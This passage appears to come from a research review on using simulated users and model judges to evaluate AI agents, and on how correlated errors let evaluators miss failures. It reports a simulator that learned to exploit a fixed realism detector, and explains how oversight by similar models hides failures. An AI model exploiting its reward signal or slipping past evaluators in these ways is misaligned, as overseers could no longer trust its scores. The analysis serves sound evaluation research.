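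Transcripts show that information was lost at two points. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out relevant facts. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answer. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were not good at picking the right one.

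Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told it that it was a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right response 57.3% of the time, which was no closer to the human result than asking the models directly. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which closed more than half of the gap between the 94.9% the models scored when asked directly and the human result. A developer who relied on the simulation would still have expected nearly twice the human success rate at this task.

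The simulation was also poor at showing which scenarios were dangerous. A scenario's simulated score for the right response only weakly predicted its human score, with regression slopes between 0.20 and 0.33. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between scenarios in simulation corresponds to a 10-point difference with people. For naming conditions, the slopes were zero or slightly negative. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, the margins of error are wide and a modest relation may exist, but a developer could not use these results to find the scenarios where people fail.

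One likely reason is that a prompt can't remove a model's knowledge. GPT-4o can be told to use lay language, but it can still recognise the right diagnosis when the chatbot offers it, something people struggled to do. The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients were right about the response or all ten were wrong.

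### Tutoring and document writing

The most favourable results for simulated users come from Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine AI assistants to work through a maths problem or write a document such as an email or blog post. Each person rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user with the same assistant on the same problem or topic, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated the assistant.

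With a plain prompt, the simulator wrote long, polite messages, averaging 90 words in the maths conversations, compared with 16 for people. So the researchers gave it a profile of the person it was replacing. A profile could cover what the person knew, what they wanted from the document, and how they wrote and reacted, including habits such as avoiding mathematical notation. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) at three levels of detail. The middle level groups conversations by assistant and by either difficulty or document type.

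| Task and simulator | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Maths, profile of interaction style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues base their conclusion on the middle column, where profiles clearly helped. The simulated conversations cost about 10 cents each, against 5 to 7 dollars with people. The other two columns support the conclusion less clearly. The simulator predicts the rating of any single conversation poorly, but so do people. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point 42% of the time. Most developers want to know how assistants rank, and the plain prompt already ranked the nine maths tutors nearly perfectly, so the profile did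 not improve the ranking. For documents, the correlations are low partly because people rated most of the assistants about the same, with seven of the nine averaging between 8.45 and 8.82.

*SimulatorArena* also makes it possible to separate a simulated user's two jobs, holding the conversation and rating it. When GPT-4o rated the real human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents, measured over the 27 groups. Simulating the human side of the conversation as well lowered the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. This further loss was small in maths but considerably larger in document writing.

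The main weakness is that GPT-4o extracted the profiles from the same conversations whose ratings the simulator was supposed to reproduce. If a person was short-tempered because the tutor was bad, the profile describes a short-tempered person, and the simulator is then short-tempered with the same tutor. That would raise the correlation without making the simulator better at judging a new assistant. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a known way for simulators to fail, since a profile can turn annoyance with one agent into a permanent trait. Simulators trained on human data may depend less on such profiles. They have also been tested on *SimulatorArena*'s conversations, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators' ratings followed the human ratings more closely than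 prompted simulators' ratings did.

As in Shi and colleagues' restaurant experiment, realistic messages did not guarantee useful results. In maths, the simulator that a model was least able to distinguish from a real user had a correlation of only 0.63 with human ratings across the 27 groups.

### Participants who also play a part

In the τ-bench and medical studies, the human participants were also playing roles. A shopper who owns a thermostat knows which phone system it has to work with, but a participant has to find this in a paragraph of instructions and may overlook it. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Real customers would make some of the same errors as the human participants, but other errors arise because participants are paid to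 follow instructions about someone else's needs. The more errors role-playing causes, the more the human success rate understates how well the agent would do with real customers.

Other features of the studies have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which a model judged that participants had played their role properly, which probably removed some of the confusion and carelessness of real customers. Bean and colleagues' participants had no pain and nothing to fear, and the researchers note that they could not study the effect of stress. *SimulatorArena* comes closest to ordinary use, because people chose their own maths problem or topic.

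Stronger models have since replaced all the agents in these studies. A stronger agent might narrow the gap between simulated and human users by drawing missing details out of vague customers, or widen it by gaining more from a cooperative simulator. The kinds of behaviour behind the gaps are therefore more likely to hold today than the sizes of the gaps.

### Wrong success rate, right ranking

A developer choosing between two agents may only need a simulation to rank them correctly. If the agents succeed with 60% and 50% of people, and with 75% and 65% of simulated users, the simulation overstates both rates but still identifies the better agent. But a simulator may inflate one agent's success rate more than the other's. An agent that is bad at asking for missing details gains the most from a simulated customer who volunteers them, so it could outperform the other agent in simulation but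 do worse with people. Neither τ-bench study can show how often this happens, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that five simulators kept nearly the same order of realism, but the researchers had no conversations between people and that agent.

Studies with several assistants, including the one of maths tutors in *SimulatorArena*, give simulation some support. In another, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The versions differed in whether and how the researchers had adapted them to users' preferences. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment. It ranked the four versions in the same overall order as people did, but predicted individual judgements far less well than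 people's own earlier choices did. It also raised different topics, and an answer's position affected its choices more than people's. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because the ranking covers only four versions.

A simulator can rank agents well without imitating users closely. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents to build things such as web apps and games. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* came closest to the reference ranking of agents, but a different one behaved most like the users.

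They also deliberately spoiled simulators in ten ways and checked whether existing quality measures detected the flaws. Three sets of measures, adapted from *SimulatorArena* and two other projects, each detected only five or six of the ten. All three missed a simulator that favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' ranks. Their combined scores were even higher for simulated users instructed to accept broken work than for normal ones. Such users directly produce hidden failures, so a good realism score does not protect against them.

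This is a reason to check the ranking itself with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the ranking holds. Researchers can also use the results from such a sample to correct the simulated success rates statistically.

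## Simulators trained on human conversations

If role-played users are too polite and too helpful, one remedy is to train simulators on what people actually typed to chatbots. Several groups have done this, and their simulators write more like people. There is much less evidence that testing with them gives a more accurate estimate of how often an agent succeeds.

### Why assistants play users badly

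Companies train assistant models to give complete, well-organised answers, but people asking for help leave things out, correct themselves and stop when they have what they want. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a prompt can override assistant training. In one test, GPT-4o played a user who asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. Someone who wanted help would not supply one, but GPT-4o did about 61% of the time. It also hardly ever ended a conversation where the real user had.

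Developers can write more detailed instructions, but some models exaggerate the behavior they describe. Some τ-bench tasks include directions on how the customer should behave. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran six simulators with and without these directions. When the directions called for an "extremely distraught" customer, Meta's Llama 3 70B included stage directions for sobbing in its messages, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with directions and 514 without. Zhu and colleagues call this exaggeration directive amplification.

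Without the stage directions, the agent's average success in the shop tasks rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, with increases for all six simulators. The average in the airline tasks hardly changed. A τ-bench shop score therefore depends partly on how much the simulator exaggerates when it follows the directions, although some of the increase probably came from removing demands intended to make the tasks hard.

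Zhu and colleagues replaced the directions with profiles of real users. They had GPT-4o extract 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each profile contains up to 15 commands with examples from the person's messages, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation. A judge model compared simulated conversations with the real ones on five points, and the match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3% with profiles. One of the five, technical knowledge, matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. The other four improved greatly, from an average of about 7% to 33%, but still failed to match about two-thirds of the time.

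Simulators sometimes followed their profiles at the expense of the task. In one airline task, the simulator without a profile named the two reservations to cancel. With a terse profile, it asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. A real customer, however terse, would know which two to cancel, though Zhu and colleagues consider such failures a realistic stress test. The profiles lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.2 percentage points in the airline tasks and 3.5 in the shop tasks. Changes for individual simulators ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, so averages this small could easily be due to chance.

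### Reversing the training target

Naous and colleagues changed the training instead of the prompt. An assistant model learns to predict the assistant's next message from the conversation so far. Their model, UserLM, learns from the same kind of transcript but predicts the user's messages. Training increases

Σ_t log P(u_t | c, u_1, a_1, …, u_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

where u_t is the user's message at turn t, the a's are the assistant's messages, and c is a short statement of what the user wants. After the assistant's last message, the correct prediction is an end marker, so the model also learns when people leave. The researchers turned 343,951 WildChat conversations into about a million training examples.

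A developer cannot steer the simulator towards a task without the statement c, but c has to be fairly vague. If it contains every detail, the simulator just copies the details out. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o summarise the aim of each conversation without the specifics.

UserLM also worked better when the researchers started from a base model, which has been trained to continue text of all kinds but not yet turned into an assistant. The version with 8 billion parameters, UserLM-8B, predicted user messages in a separate collection with a perplexity of 7.4, which is about as uncertain as choosing among seven equally likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). The assistant version of the same Llama model had a perplexity of 36.3. In the multiple-choice test, UserLM-8B kept to the user's role 94% of the time. A detector of AI-written text gave its messages an average 80% chance of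 being human-written, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

### Harder, or off task?

Naous and colleagues then tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks, with ten conversations per task. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They describe the lower figure as a more realistic estimate, but they did not test the assistant with human users on these tasks, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the score it would get with people.

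An assistant's score can fall because the simulated user is realistic or because it leaves out part of the problem. UserLM-8B conveyed 76.7% of the information in the task, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o. It also added demands 43.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Some were things people often do, such as giving an example test case. Others changed the task, such as forbidding Python's built-in min and max functions. If the scoring still checks only the original task, an assistant could fail because it did what the user asked.

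Zhou and colleagues' τ-bench results also suggest that UserLM-8B strays from its task. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and its messages contained 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses) on average, compared with 2.6 for people. Its User-Sim Index was only 62.0. UserLM-8B had learned from people's chats with ChatGPT, with only a vague aim as its instruction, whereas τ-bench supplies a paragraph of order details. Its natural style in the chat setting did not carry over to τ-bench, where its style was no closer to people's than GPT-4o's was.

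In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) divided each user's aim into between one and seven pieces of information and measured how many the simulator conveyed. UserLM-8B conveyed 88% of the information when there was one piece and 47% when there were seven. This supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation that agents do badly with UserLM-8B on τ-bench because the simulator fails to follow the task.

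### Natural and on task at once

Gul and colleagues tried to fix this with UserLM-2.0. They first trained a model to predict user messages, as before, and then applied reinforcement learning to the simulator itself, with the reward

r = r_quality × (r_coverage + r_naturalness + r_termination).

The quality term is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or takes on the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the pieces of information that the simulator conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a detector, a small model trained to separate real from simulated users, classifies the conversation as more likely real than not. The last term adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation once it has conveyed everything, and subtracts 0.2 if it ends the conversation too early.

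When Gul and colleagues kept the detector fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to exploit it with longer messages and fewer turns, just as an agent can exploit a simulator. In the final tests, its conversations passed as natural 11.3% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a version trained without a naturalness reward. The researchers therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's recent conversations.

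A conversation counts as valid in the table if it conveys at least 80% of the information, ends properly, has no quality faults and passes as natural.

| User | Information conveyed (%) | Passed as natural (%) | Valid (%) | Valid with seven pieces of information (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, role-played | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 0 |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 | 0 |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 | 3 |
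| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 | 13 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 | 82 |

UserLM-2.0 clearly improves on the best previously released simulator, which produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time. But the naturalness test is lenient, because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors classifies it as real. The strictest detector, which the researchers trained separately on each simulator's output, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. The simulator became better at the task but, by that measure, easier to recognise as a simulator. It still fails on most complicated tasks.

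### Passing as human

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, made passing as human the main goal of training. A judge model reads a user's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1 (the real message looks more human) to 7 (the simulated one does), and the simulator's reward is

(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

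The cap at 5 is there because simulators in early trials learned to look more human than the humans.

The researchers then asked 360 people which of two messages the real user had written. Participants chose the simulated message 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for comments on the discussion site Reddit. For chatbot conversations, they already chose messages from a simulator without the special reward 49% of the time. A rate above 50% means the simulated messages fitted readers' expectations of the user better than the user's own messages did. A simulator trained to meet expectations may leave out the odd things that real people do.

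Single messages are also easier to fake than whole conversations. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a Google study of clothes shopping in which a trained detector recognised nearly all simulated conversations. Even a simulator fine-tuned on the study's own shoppers was recognisable by its flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking. These differences may not matter much for estimating success rates, since good grammar alone is unlikely to determine whether an agent finds the right item.

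### MIMESIS and a borrowed human result

The most elaborate of these simulators is MIMESIS, which Meta released in October 2026. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) first trained it to predict people's next messages, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections. Training on messages alone nearly eliminated the model's reasoning, and its accuracy on one test fell from 60.7% to 25.7%. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 2,155 conversations in which users had recorded why they sent each message and how they reacted to the reply. The model learned from these notes to write private reasoning before each message, and its accuracy rose to 63.0%.

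The last stage was reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. In some of them, the simulator played a customer who showed one of 13 awkward behaviours, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard or adding requirements after the agent had made progress. The reward for these conversations was

r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5,

where e measures whether the behaviour appeared, p whether it came at a suitable point, n naturalness and c consistency with the task. A simulator could ignore the facts of the case and still earn 0.9, but consistency hardly changed during training. In a third of the conversations the customer had no awkward behaviour to show, so that the simulator would not become difficult all the time.

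The fidelity results are good but uneven. On a version of the User-Sim Index without the survey ratings, the larger MIMESIS model (9 billion parameters) scored 80.2, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 80.4 for Osim-8B, an earlier trained simulator. It matched people's style less closely than GPT-5.5 did, but matched their reactions to errors much more closely. On *SimulatorArena*'s tasks, a judge model could tell its conversations from human ones 88.7% of the time.

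On *RealUserSim*'s comparison with real conversations, MIMESIS matched 94.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5 matched 80.6%. These figures are probably not comparable with the 45.3% that Zhu and colleagues reported for GPT-4o with profiles, because the judging or the set-up likely differed. In the newer tests, even a small Qwen model without user training matched people's persona 71.8% of the time, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4o with profiles in the original study.

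MIMESIS also leads the SOUL-Index, a collection of 23 tests of human simulation, with a score of 65.7 to Claude Opus 5's 64.9. However, its reinforcement learning included tasks from those tests, and GPT-5.5 served as a judge in both training and evaluation, so a lead of less than one point is weak evidence that MIMESIS simulates people better.

Its most impressive result is a calibration error of 6.9 points on τ-bench, compared with 13.5 for Osim-8B, 18.8 for GPT-5.5 and 8.1 between groups of people. This error depends on the agent's success rate with human users. Phan and colleagues state that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, exactly the rate Zhou and colleagues had found with a GPT-5.2 agent.

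Phan and colleagues almost certainly reused the human result from the earlier study. For groups of people compared with each other, they also list the same calibration error as that study and the same four behaviour scores when rounded to one decimal place. They left out the ratings part of the index because they did not have the survey answers, which a new study of this kind would normally have collected.

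The comparison then changes both the user and the agent, because people talked to GPT-5.2 and the simulators talked to GPT-5.5. When Zhou and colleagues tried a Gemini agent, they warned that their human results were not directly comparable. Suppose GPT-5.5 would succeed with 72% of people. The latest general-purpose simulators, with which it succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time, would then overstate its success by 10 to 12 points instead of 19 to 21. A simulator that exactly reproduced the human result of 63.6% would understate it by 8. Phan and colleagues may have misnamed the agent, in which case the comparison stands. Otherwise, someone needs to test GPT-5.5 with people before the 6.9 can count as evidence of good calibration.

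The simulators are still comparable because they all faced the same agent. The agent succeeded less often with MIMESIS and the other trained simulators than with the latest general-purpose models. But it succeeded least often, about 48% of the time, with two small Qwen models that had not been trained to act as users. So a lower success rate alone doesn't show that a simulator is realistic.

### New agents and missing users

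A trained simulator learns how people responded to the agents in its training data, but developers usually want to know how people will respond to a new agent. Engineers had the same difficulty with recorded telephone calls in the 1990s. Google's researchers tested for this problem with what they call counterfactual validation. They collected more than 4,000 human conversations in which shoppers were randomly assigned, without their knowledge, to a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one that subtly misread keywords and used a degraded search function. They then fitted simulators only to conversations with the good assistant and had them talk to the bad one.

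When the shopping assistant was made worse, a simulator that relied on a prompt alone stayed polite and patient. The fine-tuned simulator became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had. So did a third simulator, which looked up similar human conversations and used them as examples. This is good evidence that a simulator can learn more than the particular exchanges in its data. But even good shopping assistants sometimes disappoint people, so the training data probably contained some frustration. The test is weaker evidence of how a simulator would react to an agent that behaves in a new way, for instance by spending the customer's money without asking. UserLM-2.0 has a similar limit, because it learned from chats without tools or files and practised with only one assistant model.

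Training data can also underrepresent some groups. Zhu and colleagues had 1,385 profiles of users under 25 and only 38 of users aged 55 or over. They guessed some of these ages with a method that was right in 56% of the cases they could check. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent had its lowest success rate with AAVE speakers over 55, so the logs may have the least data on the people an agent serves worst.

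Cleaning the data removes more people. Gul and colleagues dropped every conversation with only one user message, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those with at least three substantive turns. These filters make sense for studying long conversations, but they exclude anyone who left after one useless answer. A simulator trained on the remaining conversations will probably be more persistent than real users.

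More data from the same source would not solve this. Naous and colleagues recommend using simulators to find flaws that affect users in general and working directly with people to learn about experts or particular groups. A company with mostly older customers would need conversations with those customers to train a simulator and to check it.

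## How shared errors hide failures: the probabilities

The share of cases that end as hidden failures depends on how often the agent fails and how often its evaluator (a simulated customer who rates the agent, or a separate judge) misses a failure:

P(hidden failure) = P(agent fails) × P(evaluator misses it | agent fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". The last term covers only the cases the agent got wrong. It is easy to confuse with the evaluator's overall error rate, but these cases may be much harder to judge than the average case.

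### When both are wrong 10% of the time

Suppose the agent fails on 10% of cases and the evaluator gives the wrong verdict on 10%. If their errors are independent, the evaluator misses 10% of the failures, so 1% of all cases are hidden failures. If their errors have a correlation of φ, the probability that both are wrong is

a·e + φ √[a(1 − a) · e(1 − e)],

where a is the agent's error rate and e is the evaluator's. With φ = 0.5 this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Now 5.5% of cases are hidden failures, and the evaluator misses 55% of the agent's failures instead of 10%. A correlation of 0.5 is not far-fetched, since Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.56 between leading judge models that were each 91–93% accurate.

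| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success, recorded as success | 81% | 85.5% |
| Success, recorded as failure | 9% | 4.5% |
| Failure, recorded as failure | 9% | 4.5% |
| Failure, recorded as success (hidden) | 1% | 5.5% |
| Recorded success rate | 82% | 91% |

The evaluator is right 90% of the time in both columns, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The recorded success rate is misleading. The agent's true rate is 90%, and the evaluator with correlated errors records 91%, while the independent one records 82%. The correlated evaluator comes closer because its missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out. A developer who compared only the overall rates would choose this evaluator, even though it misses more than half of the failures. To notice the problem, the developer would need to count how many of a set of known failures the evaluator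 catches.

Better models would reduce the number of hidden failures, but not necessarily the share of the agent's failures that the evaluator misses. If both error rates fell to 2% and the correlation stayed at 0.5, hidden failures would fall to about 1% of cases, but the evaluator would still miss 51% of the agent's failures. If the errors were independent, only 0.04% of cases would be hidden failures.

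### Why separate work fails on the same cases

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This method would be very reliable if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that the versions generally won't fail independently, even if the teams never communicate.

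Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

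The figures in the worked example can arise without any similarity between the agent and the evaluator, if some cases are hard for both. Suppose 18% of cases are hard, each model errs on 55% of those, and neither errs on the rest. Each is then wrong on about 10% of all cases, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, even though their errors are independent within the hard cases. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that two models learned the same mistakes. The number of hidden failures is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because replacing the evaluator won't help much if every available evaluator finds the same cases hard.

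### Adding more judges

Several judges may catch what one misses, depending on how difficulty varies across cases. A convenient assumption is that θ follows a beta distribution, which gives the beta-binomial model. Nicola and Goyal (1990) proposed this model for N-version programs in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*. With an average error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, nearly every model gets most cases right, but more than half of the models are wrong on about 8% of cases.

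In this model, once k models in a row have erred on a case, the next one errs with probability (k + 0.1) / (k + 1). When the agent has failed, the first judge misses the failure 55% of the time. If it does, the case is probably a hard one, so the second judge misses it 70% of the time, and the third, after two misses, 77.5% of the time. All three miss the failure with probability

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.775 ≈ 0.30.

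Three independent judges would all miss only 0.1% of failures (0.1³).

The 30% assumes that one objection is enough to flag a conversation. If the judges vote by majority, they miss 56% of failures, slightly more than a single judge does, and a very large panel would miss about 57%. Majority voting corrects the mistakes of individual judges, but on the hardest cases most of the panel is wrong. Flagging a conversation on any single objection catches more failures, though even ten judges would all miss 12% of them. It also raises more false alarms, on about 10% of the agent's successes with three judges, compared with 5% with one.

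These figures depend on the beta distribution as well as the correlation. In the earlier example, where 18% of cases were equally hard and the rest caused no errors, three judges would all miss 17% of failures instead of 30%. But in practice, unanimous judges are less reliable than independence predicts. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), unanimous verdicts from nine judges were right 90.9% of the time on one language task, compared with 99.99% if their votes had been independent.

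### Programs written by people and by AI

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

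Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher is not an obvious explanation. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

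Knight and Leveson also criticised testing two programs against each other and treating any matching output as correct. Two earlier experiments had done this, so they could not have detected errors that both programs made. A test has the same weakness if it counts a task as done whenever the agent and the simulated customer agree.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used the original specification with five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest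 circle that contains them.

Using different coding systems helped only slightly. When both programs in a pair had failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system.

Redundancy still helped in both experiments. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs from the 1986 experiment, deciding by vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. In the AI experiment, voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed most of the failures caused by one bad program, but it could not remove failures that at least two of the three programs shared.

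### Choosing an evaluator with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The probability that both fail becomes

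E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than they would be under independence. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are exchanges, where it fails 18% of the time, and half are refunds, where it fails 2% of the time. An evaluator that is also wrong on 18% of exchanges and 2% of refunds would leave 1.64% of all cases as hidden failures. If the evaluator's two error rates were swapped, it would still be wrong on 10% of cases overall, but only 0.36% would be hidden failures.

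Few developers could show that two language models have opposite weaknesses, but pairing a language model with an evaluator that works differently may come closer to that. τ-bench's scoring program compares databases and doesn't use the agent's explanation, so a persuasive account of the wrong exchange can't affect the score. The program can miss other failures, such as a skipped confirmation, but those misses have little to do with whether a customer model would be fooled.

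Switching to a model from another family is easier and may help somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. In the worked example, that difference would reduce the share of missed failures from 58% to 41%.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that diversity can make a combined system worse if the different method is much less reliable. In the worked example, if an evaluator with independent errors were wrong on 30% of cases, it would miss 30% of failures, while the more accurate evaluator with correlated errors would miss 55%. But the less accurate evaluator would also raise false alarms on 30% of the agent's successes instead of 5%, and someone would have to deal with them.

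### How selection makes errors dependent

An agent's errors and an evaluator's errors can start out independent but become dependent when a developer uses the evaluator to improve the agent. Suppose an agent fails on ten kinds of request, each making up 1% of cases, and the evaluator catches every failure except those on one kind. The developer fixes every failure the evaluator reports. The agent now fails on 1% of cases instead of 10%, but the evaluator misses all the remaining failures and gives the agent a perfect score. The share of failures it misses has risen from 10% to 100%, although the evaluator hasn't changed. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in N-version programming, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

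Picking the best-scoring agent has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus the evaluator's error,

S = Q + E,

where Q and E are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws is

n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ(x) is the normal density (not the correlation above) and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. For n = 16, which falls within the range of Teichroew's *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics* (1956), the result is 1.766. The best of 16 candidates therefore has an expected score of 1.766 × √2 ≈ 2.50.

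Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winner's expected quality is about 1.25, and the evaluator overrates it by another 1.25 on average, even though the evaluator's errors average zero across all the candidates. Selection still helps, because a candidate picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. A perfect evaluator would pick one with an expected quality of 1.77.

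If the evaluator makes the same errors each time, retesting the winner with it would produce the same inflated score. A new evaluator with independent errors would give the winner an average score of 1.25. Choosing the winner by the average of two evaluators' scores would raise its expected quality to 1.44 if their errors were independent, but only to 1.33 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

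Choosing from more candidates widens the gap between score and quality. With 1,000 candidates, the expected score is about 4.58 and the expected quality about 2.29. Quality still rises with the number of candidates in this model. Overoptimisation, where real performance eventually falls as the score rises, requires another condition, such as a few candidates with extremely large errors.

### Severity and missing cases

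These calculations count every failure equally. An evaluator that misses 55% of failures might be missing clumsy apologies and catching every wrong refund, or the reverse. To measure the harm, a company would have to estimate the failure rate and the missed share separately for each kind of failure, then weight the results by how much harm each kind does. Serious failures are often rare, so those estimates would need many more cases.

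The formula also takes the set of cases as given, but a simulated user helps create them. Suppose 20% of real customers leave out their order number, and the agent mishandles half of those conversations. If the simulated customer always supplies the number, the test will miss failures that affect 10% of real conversations, even with a perfect judge. These aren't hidden failures in the sense used here, because they never occur in the test. Littlewood and colleagues likewise point out that software tests predict how reliable a program will be in use only if the test cases arise as they would in use. A simulator can also create failures that would be rare with real people, as UserLM-8B probably did when it added demands that weren't part of the task.

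## Measurements of shared errors among language models

Researchers have mostly used multiple-choice exams, which come with an answer key, to measure how often language models are wrong on the same cases. They find that models make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. Researchers have mostly used pairs of written answers to measure whether models used as judges favour related models. Most judges do, though the amount varies with the task and the model, and one judge disfavoured answers from related models.

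### Error consistency and CAPA

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will match on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). Error consistency measures how far the actual match exceeds that level:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. If c_obs is 91% and c_exp is 82%, then k = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two equally accurate models, k equals the correlation φ in the probability model above.

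Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two weaknesses of this measure. It counts two different wrong answers as a match, and it ignores how confident each model was. Their own measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula but uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Observed agreement becomes the probability that both models pick the same option if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities:

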